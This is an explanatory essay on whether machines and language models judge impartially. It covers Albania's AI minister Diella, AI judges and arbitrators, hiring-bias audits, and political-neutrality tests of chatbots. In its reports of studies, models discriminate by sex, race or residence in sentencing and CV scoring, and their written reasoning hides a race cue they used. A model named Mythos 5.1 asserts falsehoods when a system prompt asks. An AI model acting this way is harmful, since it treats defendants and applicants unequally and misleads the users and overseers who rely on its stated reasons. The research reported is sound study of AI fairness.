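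Then AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, became the subject of a corruption case. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials (Shehu, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not yet indicted anyone (IntelliNews, *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026). The suspect tenders did not include the one for Diella's development. The investigation continued in October, when the former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month (Gazeta Shqip, *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj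 del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*).

Rama's claims became more modest. "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" he said at an event covered in Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that Albania had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). In November he presented a new procurement system in which Diella would oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports him saying that Diella was still being prepared for this work, and adds that humans would still make the decisions. He still promised "absolute transparency". Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual, krahas “Diellës”*, reported that a second virtual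 assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

Porter's thesis fits this case well in one respect, because Rama's government needed to convince the European Union and its own citizens that it was not favouring friends. The opposition disputed the election that had returned the government to power. But the government announced an impartial minister without publishing any rules for judging bids, whereas the Army Corps eventually had to follow written rules that its enemies could check.

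Commercial motives explain less in this case. Microsoft helped to launch Diella, but the promise came from a prime minister, who stood to gain politically. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella had given the opposition an avatar to argue about instead of the government's programme. Diella also brought international prestige by winning an award at a government summit in Dubai in February 2026.

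There is little sign that Rama wanted a machine to take the blame. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and he told a British radio station that Diella was his responsibility, according to Euronews Albania's *Rama*. There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender, so it has not really been tested who would be held accountable. A losing bidder who suspected bias would need to know whom to sue, but the lawyer Sokol Hazizaj argues that Albanian law does not define who is accountable for what an AI system does.

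Jakes reported in the *New York Times* early in 2026 that Diella's own messages described it as having no ambitions or personal interests, an explicit appeal to what people expect of machines. Bribery and intimidation work on people who want money or fear for their safety, and a program does neither. But the people who build and instruct Diella may have ambitions and interests of their own. Jakes also found that nobody could measure its effect on corruption.

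Rama was right that Albania has a serious corruption problem and that nobody can bribe Diella with cash. But people can rig a tender before anyone evaluates the bids. Suppose an official writes a specification for 500 laptops that only a friend's model meets. An incorruptible evaluator will correctly reject every other bid, and the friend will win. Impartial scoring also doesn't protect bidders from intimidation. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

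### Are these only the famous failures?

When Rama presented the new procurement system, he complained that one failed operation becomes a public scandal while 60,000 successful ones in the same year are not news. He thought people judged public tenders the same way. To counter this, he said that the share of procurement procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. This was a better kind of evidence than a single success, but Diella was still in preparation and can hardly have caused the fall. The figure also would not show whether someone had threatened a rival bidder during a competition.

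His complaint applies to the history of machines too. COMPAS, the Shirley cards and the St George's program are well known because something went wrong. Suppose inventors promise that 1,000 instruments are impartial, and 50 turn out to be seriously biased. If historians write about 80% of the failures and 2% of the successes, readers will learn about 40 failures and 19 successes. They will think about two-thirds of such instruments fail, when the true figure is one in 20.

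The objection seriously weakens any estimate of how often these claims fail. It is less of a problem for the observation that people keep making them, because a few dozen examples from different centuries are enough to show that. It is also no defense of any particular instrument, since COMPAS's error rates don't depend on how many other scores worked well.

A fair sample would have to start from a list compiled without knowing how the instruments turned out, such as every measuring or scoring device that one country's courts, hospitals and lenders adopted between two dates. Old purchasing records and trade catalogues could supply the names. The list would need to include unremarkable successes, like weighbridges and photo-finish cameras, as well as instruments that users quietly abandoned. It would also need instruments whose makers never promised impartiality, to test whether the promise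 makes any difference.

Researchers would then have to test each instrument the same way, by asking whether its errors fell unequally on different groups and whether the people it replaced had done better. A human choice inside the machine could not count as failure, because every machine has at least one. Many instruments would have no answer on record, and counting those as successes would be as misleading as leaving out the weighbridges. The Shirley cards, for example, were in use for decades before anyone outside the industry studied them.

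For face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has come fairly close to such a sample. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that error rates differed between demographic groups for most of them, though some of the algorithms for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives. The developers had volunteered their software, so the test did not include any algorithms that companies chose not to submit.

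## Are language models impartial judges of people and disputes?

A language model can read both sides of a dispute and write a reasoned decision, which no parole table or bail score could do. Some lawyers now argue for letting it do so. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), published on Inforrm's Blog, reproduces the opening speech from a debate at a media law conference. The blog credits the speech to Claude, Anthropic's language model, "as told to" the lawyer Zoe McCallum, and notes that the views may not be either author's own.

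McCallum argued that an AI judge never gets hungry or has a bad morning, and that it can be consistent because it has access to every past decision. It might also clear the Crown Court's backlog of 80,000 cases. If it turns out to be biased, its developers can choose better training data, whereas courses on unconscious bias do little for human judges. McCallum added that only 1.6% of judges are black and that 70% used to be barristers.

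Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds in a speech. The point about hunger comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, in which judges granted far more requests just after a meal break. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order, and that prisoners without lawyers, who seldom succeeded, tended to go last before each break. McCallum's notes cite these critics. The diversity figures describe who the judges are but don't measure how they decide.

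Businesses can already use something close to an AI judge. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. The American Arbitration Association and its international division offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association's president, Bridget McCormack, said that pairing AI with human oversight set "a new standard for fairness, efficiency, and trust". The parties submit their arguments, the system summarises them, and each side can comment on the summaries. The system then drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review and, if necessary, revise.

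The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an explanation that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". The association trained the system on its own past construction awards. If its arbitrators had tended to favour large contractors over small ones, the system could learn the same bias, as the admissions program at St George's did from the selectors. Letting the parties comment on the summaries helps correct misreadings, but it would not reveal such a bias.

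Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), the founders of a rival service, Arbitrus.ai, promise more in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. They write that their system already performs "just as well as human arbitrators" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000.

### A war crimes appeal in four versions

Coan and Surden (2025) trace the hope of removing the judge's personality from judging back at least to Jeremy Bentham, and think the "seeming neutrality" of language models has revived it. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested how far a model fulfills that hope.

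They borrowed an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in an international war crimes case, based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The researchers created four versions of the case by describing the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and by making the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts are supposed to follow. If decisions differ between the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions when the precedent is the same, the description must have caused the difference.

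The sympathetic description swayed the human judges more than precedent did. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a group of law students who had taken the same test did the opposite, following precedent and ignoring sympathy. With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges decided each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent on the judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

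The same researchers have since run a second test, comparing a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges. In the test case, a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a crash, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each party was, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to apply the law of the state where the crash happened, while a standard might require the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute, which leaves more to the judge. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so in 52% of cases.

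### Is the stricter judge the better one?

These results seem to show that the model was less biased. A judge who bends the law for a charming defendant is unfair to an unpleasant one, who has the same right to a correct decision. But the students also followed the law more closely than the judges, and few people would replace federal judges with students. A Washington Post column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* called the finding evidence of either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

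Legal theorists have argued for generations about how strictly judges should follow rules. Formalists think judges should apply a rule as it stands and leave its faults to the legislature. Realists reply that judges always draw on experience and a sense of fairness, and often should, because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case. Suppose the two friends in the crash case live in a state with no limit on damages but crash a mile over the border, in a state that caps damages. A formalist applies the cap if the rule is to use the law of the place where the crash happened. A realist may ask why the injured friend should lose a large part of the compensation because of that mile.

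A court that preferred GPT-5 to its judges because of this experiment would therefore be choosing formalism. That may be a good choice, since formalism makes decisions predictable and gives judges less room for favouritism, but it means taking a position on what judges are for and accepting whatever values the legislature put into the rule. Posner and Saran conclude that whether the model judged better may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that have "stumped scholars for centuries". They also acknowledge that some of the judges' errors when applying a standard may have been a proper use of discretion.

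*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) is Posner and Saran's public summary of their first paper. A language model drafted the summary, and they edited it lightly. It suggests that AI could be valuable in cases where strict rule-following is desirable and emotion might cloud judgement. Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that the model is strict because models learn law from judges' published opinions. In these opinions, judges present every decision as the result of legal rules and rarely acknowledge when sympathy changed the outcome.

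### Cases the rules do not settle

In both experiments the law pointed to one correct answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested models on cases where it did not. They took 500 split decisions by panels of American appeal judges, summarised the facts and the arguments on both sides, and gave each model the same text 20 times, using the settings that should make its answers vary least.

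Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert comparing pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound reasoning in any of them. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next. A human panel that splits two to one is hardly more certain, and newer models may well be more consistent. But a model's consistency on clear rules doesn't guarantee consistency on close cases. Posner said in the lecture that if a close case comes down to a coin toss, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

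A model may also favour the side with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judges, some of them the same model with different settings, decided the cases. Each advocate argued both sides of every case equally often on average, so each would win about half the time if only the merits mattered.

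For any two advocates, the researchers measured how persuadable a judge was as

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of cases each advocate won and *n* is the number they argued against each other. An advocate who wins 75 of 100 cases and loses 25 produces a score of 50/200, or 0.25, which is how far the winning rate departs from a half. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, the range was from 63% to over 90%.

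Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should be open to argument. A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign, since a judge that always picks the side presented first would score zero. Better lawyers win more often before human judges too. The study does not compare models with human judges, so it leaves open whether a poor litigant would do better before a model. Its results do count against the idea that a model judges a case on its merits regardless of how well each side argues.

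Models can also agree on the facts but disagree about values. Suppose a supplier has promised goods to one buyer, but a second offers so much more that the supplier could compensate the first in full and still come out ahead. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with breaking the contract, while others regard it as breaking a promise. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that five AI systems all correctly calculated the point at which breaking the contract would pay, about $2,001. Yet GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. When the models were told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 became 24.4 percentage points more likely to recommend it and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less likely.

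Rizner works for a legal software company, and the models were advising a client rather than deciding a case. But an arbitrator may also have to decide how seriously to take a deliberate breach. Two companies that agree to AI arbitration without naming the model could be leaving that decision to whoever buys the software.

### One changed fact about a defendant

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, looked for many irrelevant influences besides sympathy. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth or the judge's age, and asked models to choose a prison sentence. They left out cases where the detail mattered in law, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

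On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of the documents. Some of that could be random variation, so the researchers checked whether sentences moved consistently in one direction. Testing nearly a hundred details will produce a few apparent effects by chance, but 14 of 15 models showed more than chance would explain. Where a defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences. Defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones, as earlier research had found with human judges in China.

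The researchers also asked whether the models were less accurate for some groups than for others, which is a separate question from whether they were biased. If the real sentence was 150 months for both men and women, a model that gives men 100 months and women 200 is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. Of the 15 models, 14 also had unequal errors across groups. The researchers measured accuracy against the sentence a human judge had imposed, so a model that perfectly copied an unfair judge would have counted as accurate. Models that came closer to the real sentences tended to show more bias.

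These models would have been bad judges anyway, because their sentences were off by more than five years on average. Most were small or medium-sized, so the results may not hold for the best models of 2026. But the results help explain why GPT-4o could ignore sympathy in the war crimes appeal, where a precedent settled the outcome. Chinese sentencing law, like that of most countries, gives the judge a range, and irrelevant details have more influence when the law doesn't determine the exact sentence.

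*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), a more recent experiment, asked 20 models to play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. The 12 invented jurors had political views ranging from conservative to liberal. When the defendant added an emotional statement, the models kept the same verdict in about 70% to 80% of cases. When verdicts changed, 14 of the 20 models became harsher more often than milder. The simulated jurors were also harsher towards defendants from backgrounds unlike their own. That finding is weak evidence of how a model judges when it isn't playing a role, because the experiment told it whom to imitate. Some of the changed verdicts may also have been justified, since the statements included legal defences as well as pleas for sympathy.

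### Identical CVs under different names

*I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026), a reply to McCallum, extended the argument to career and academic evaluation. Downes wrote that even a slight test would show people to be far more biased than AI, though he also thought human judges sense differences they cannot put into words. Researchers have tested the claim about bias most directly in hiring.

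Jiafu An and colleagues published one of the largest tests of hiring bias in language models in 2025. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names that suggested different races and sexes. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

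In the experiment with employers in Boston and Chicago, 9.7% of applicants with white names received callbacks, compared with 6.5% of those with Black names. The gap was only about three percentage points, but so few applicants of either race heard back that white names received about 50% more callbacks. The earlier result looks trivial if it is compared with the 50% rather than the three points. How much a gap of that size matters depends on how many applicants get through.

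In another 2025 study, David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that differences between the CVs could not explain the result. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They favoured the candidate listed first in the prompt even more, choosing that one 63.5% of the time. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and balanced which label went to which sex, the preference for women disappeared. It was also negligible when the models rated each CV separately.

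*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes tests of newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate had been enough to remove the bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of black candidates over white ones, and women over men. The models could pick up race from clues such as a college affiliation, and their written reasoning for their decisions gave no sign of it. McCallum had hoped that an AI's reasons would reveal its thinking more openly than a judge's do.

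One study found a penalty for black men and another found an advantage for black candidates. The studies tested mostly different models, and developers adjust each new version to avoid the faults people found in the last. But both included GPT-4o, so differences between models probably don't fully explain the conflicting results. The tasks also differed, since one was to give a score out of 100 and the other was to decide whom to interview. A company can't rely on a published test of a model unless it uses the same version in much the same way, and it may need to test again after an update.

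### New York City's bias audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

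For tools that give scores, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median (the middle score). This can hide a problem. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, but one group averages two points lower.

| Who gets through | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
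| Everyone above the median | 46% | 54% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% of all candidates | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.70 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.85, but the ratio would be 0.70 for an employer who interviewed only the top 10%. You also can't tell from the ratio whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group, because nobody knows how well the rejected candidates would have done the job. Bail researchers have the same problem with defendants whom judges never released.

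In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports do not prove that employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that asks a manager to make the final decision may conclude that it has nothing to publish.

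In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know the employer used one. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

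### Tools without published results

A 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds research on justice, found no public evaluation data for 38 of the 45 AI tools for the justice system that it examined. This counts against McCallum's claim in the debate that "the machine, at least, publishes its error rate." Some of the 38 may work well, and their developers may have tested them privately, but a defendant or a judge would have to take that on trust.

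A court thinking of buying such a tool can draw some confidence from the experiments, which show that a good language model can apply a clear legal rule consistently and disregard irrelevant appeals to sympathy. But in the sentencing study, the models' mistakes usually fell unequally on different groups. None of the experiments found a model free of value choices, and the contract experiment suggests that different models will choose differently when the law leaves such a choice open. To learn how a particular tool behaves, the court would need results for that tool on cases like its own.

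Private services can offer verdicts that no court requested. One venture, Objection AI, offered AI verdicts on journalism. Suppose a newspaper reports that a company hid a safety problem, and relies on two unnamed employees. The model cannot question them. If it gives no weight to unnamed sources, it will find the story unproven, which benefits companies whose employees are afraid to be named. If it trusts the newspaper's record of accuracy, a well-known paper will win disputes that a new one would lose. Even if the service applied the same policy to every article, someone would still have to choose that policy.

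## Can a language model be politically neutral?

Since July 2025, US federal agencies have had orders to buy only politically neutral language models. President Trump signed the executive order after telling an AI summit that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), as the order is titled, sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers.

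The order gives examples of what it is meant to stop. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to make them for people of other races, which almost anyone would consider unequal treatment.

But the order also names one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. Suppose a user asks whether American employers discriminate by race. A truthful model could cite the experiment in which employers in Boston and Chicago received invented CVs and favoured those with white-sounding names. If the model adds that unconscious bias may explain the result, it offers a hypothesis that many psychologists have studied, but it also uses a concept that the order treats as dogma.

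The order is less strict than it sounds in one respect, because it allows partisan judgements that a user asks for or can readily find out about. A seller can meet the second condition by disclosing test results, specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). Read literally, the order might even let a company sell a model with a declared slant.

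### What sellers have to sign

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required them to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

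Contractors objected when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause along these lines. Many resell or build on models that other companies trained. One industry coalition wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

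The GSA largely backed down. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and that it could mean very different things to different people.

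The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and the law firm Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). In a memo issued a day later, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the original principles was mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). So the order still stands, but how explicitly a seller must promise neutrality depends on which agency is buying.

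### OpenAI's 500 questions

An agency that wants to enforce such a promise needs some way to measure neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one. The company chose 100 topics and wrote five questions on each: a neutral one, a mild and an emotionally charged liberal one, and a mild and an emotionally charged conservative one. The charged questions on immigration include the phrases "racist border militarization" (liberal) and "our country is being invaded" (conservative).

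A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's worst-scoring older models were o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did well on mild questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones.

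A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score zero. The test can therefore show that one model does better than another, but not how far either is from neutral.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one question in 1,000 were slanted, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that one in ten answers to those questions was biased.

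Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argued that the details of OpenAI's test did not match what the company said about objectivity. Four of the five faults the test looks for do concern how the model behaves towards the user, and only one concerns the balance of what it tells them. The test doesn't look for factual errors, so a calm, balanced answer could score well even if it was wrong.

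### Anthropic's opposite requests

A month later, Anthropic published a test that compares a model's answers to opposite requests. One pair, described in eWeek's *Anthropic*, asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans, strengthens healthcare, and then that the law weakens it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories.

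Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The two answers in a pair had to show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence to count as even-handed. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused a request.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
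|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

The two measures rank the models differently. Gemini came first for even-handedness and Llama came last, but Gemini acknowledged opposing views no more often than Llama did. The Claude models also had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 might have done better with one, although Gemini came first for even-handedness without one.

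Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. That is good evidence of consistency, but model graders have biases of their own, and two graders with the same bias would also agree. GPT-5 and Claude differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely said the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because that answer had not done what the user asked.

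Both companies' published figures describe models from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, performed similarly to their predecessors on bias and integrity. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent models to go along with a system prompt asking it to assert something false, if the harm seemed low. A high score for the model under its maker's instructions doesn't guarantee a neutral product, because companies that build on Claude can write their own system prompts, and Anthropic lets them configure it to reflect their own political views.

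People may also see a slant that these tests miss. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics. This finding could be consistent with Anthropic's figures, because a model might argue either side equally well on request and still lean one way when nobody assigns it a side.

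### Which questions, and whose middle?

OpenAI took many of the topics for its test from the platforms of the main American parties and added cultural issues such as parenting. According to AiNews, 20.8% of the questions covered government and institutions, 16.8% covered culture and identity, and a smaller share covered environmental policy. A test built from party platforms will mostly miss issues on which the two parties agree. If both supported a trade policy that most economists opposed, a model could present the policy as common sense without being marked down.

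Wording the questions also takes judgement. One that OpenAI classes as mildly conservative asks why the media is "so opposed to women having kids young". This assumes the media is opposed. If a model challenges the assumption, one grader might say it dismissed the user's view, and another that it corrected a mistake.

Both tests concentrate on American politics, and the midpoint between two American parties may be far from the middle elsewhere. In Britain, the main parties all support a tax-funded health service. A model that gave equal space to arguments for abolishing it would seem balanced to many Americans but eccentric to most British voters. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but those results do not establish where the middle is in each country.

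Anthropic counted all its pairs equally but acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the issues the public cares about most. With the same number of pairs for every topic, a model that handled 140 of the 150 topics perfectly and ten with complete bias would score 93%, even if those ten included abortion, guns and immigration.

Both companies also accept that facts sometimes have to take priority over balance. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". These limits are sensible, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate and how much agreement makes a consensus. The executive order has the same problem, because an honest answer will sometimes help one party.

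### Two scores for the same answers

The pair of requests about the Affordable Care Act shows that whether a model counts as neutral can depend on the definition. Suppose researchers have established six findings that favour the law, such as a fall in the number of uninsured people, and three that count against it, such as higher premiums for some people who bought their own insurance. (These totals are invented.) One model uses all six findings when asked to argue for the law and all three when asked to argue against it. Another uses three findings each time.

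Neutrality can mean giving each side equal material. The score is then the number of findings the model presents for one side divided by the number for the other, with the smaller number on top. Neutrality can also mean applying the same standard to each side's evidence. In that case, the score is based on the share of each side's available findings that the model presents, again dividing the smaller by the larger.

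| | Findings for the law | Findings against it | Equal material | Equal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Second model | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 50% |

Although neither model has said anything false, the first would look biased to a critic of the law who expected two equally strong essays. The second would look biased to a supporter because it left out half of the evidence in the law's favour.

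Anthropic's requirement of similar depth and strength of evidence is closer to equal material than to an equal standard. Equal material is easier to automate, since a grader can compare two essays without knowing anything about health policy. To measure the equal standard, someone must first decide which findings are sound, and people who disagree about the law will often disagree about that too.

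### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by survey. Researchers would ask people on each side of a controversial question whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, even if it includes other views too. The most neutral answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible, which Stray calls maximum equal approval. If 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 60% of both approve of another, the second is more neutral by this definition.

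Stray first considers the simpler idea that a model should never change anyone's political opinions. He cites an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which talking about politics with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Developers could train a model to have no such effect, but it would have to avoid good arguments and hide important facts, because either might change someone's mind. Stray concludes that a shift in opinion is not evidence of bias unless the model caused it unfairly, for example by leaving out a relevant perspective.

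His own definition is harder to apply to a question on which one side is factually wrong. Some people believe that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. But Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 Danish children and reported in 2019 that vaccinated children were no more likely than unvaccinated children to develop autism. Suppose a survey of three possible answers gave these results.

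| Answer | Approval among people who accept the evidence | Approval among people who believe in a link |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the evidence and ignores the worry | 90% | 15% |
| Explains the worry, then says that large studies found no link | 75% | 45% |
| Presents the question as open | 60% | 60% |

The third answer is misleading, but maximum equal approval selects it. The result in real surveys would depend on whether people can distinguish an answer that describes their view fairly from one that agrees with it. Many probably can, but a side that understood the rule could still withhold approval from any answer that contradicted its views.

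Stray acknowledges that the method will not always give an ideal result, and recommends it as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge". Such knowledge exists for vaccines, so the default need not apply. But someone must then decide when the evidence is strong enough to set the survey aside, and Rudner said scientists cannot make that kind of decision without a moral judgement.

A better rule might discard inaccurate answers first and then choose by approval. Stray compares his idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which does something similar by giving views space according to their prominence in reliable sources. In the vaccine example, the rule would eliminate the third answer. The second would then win if the aim were to maximize approval from the less satisfied side, though the two sides would no longer approve equally.

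### Can a model be more neutral without being neutral?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that true political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. They consider it impossible partly because people's ideas of neutrality differ, and because training data and design choices carry biases. The argument that relevance alone cannot rank every page in a search engine supports the same conclusion. An answer about immigration has to mention some consideration first and call people "illegal", "undocumented" or something else. The facts do not determine the order or the word, so the choice has to rest on some other value.

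Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. People who disagree about what perfect neutrality is can often still agree that one answer is closer to it than another. Suppose a third model wrote a full essay for the Affordable Care Act and refused to write one against it. It would score zero on both definitions, and either of the other two models would score higher on both. The definitions conflict on which of those two is more neutral. A company can therefore remove many biases without settling what neutrality is, but eventually it will reach changes that make a model more neutral by one standard and less neutral by another.

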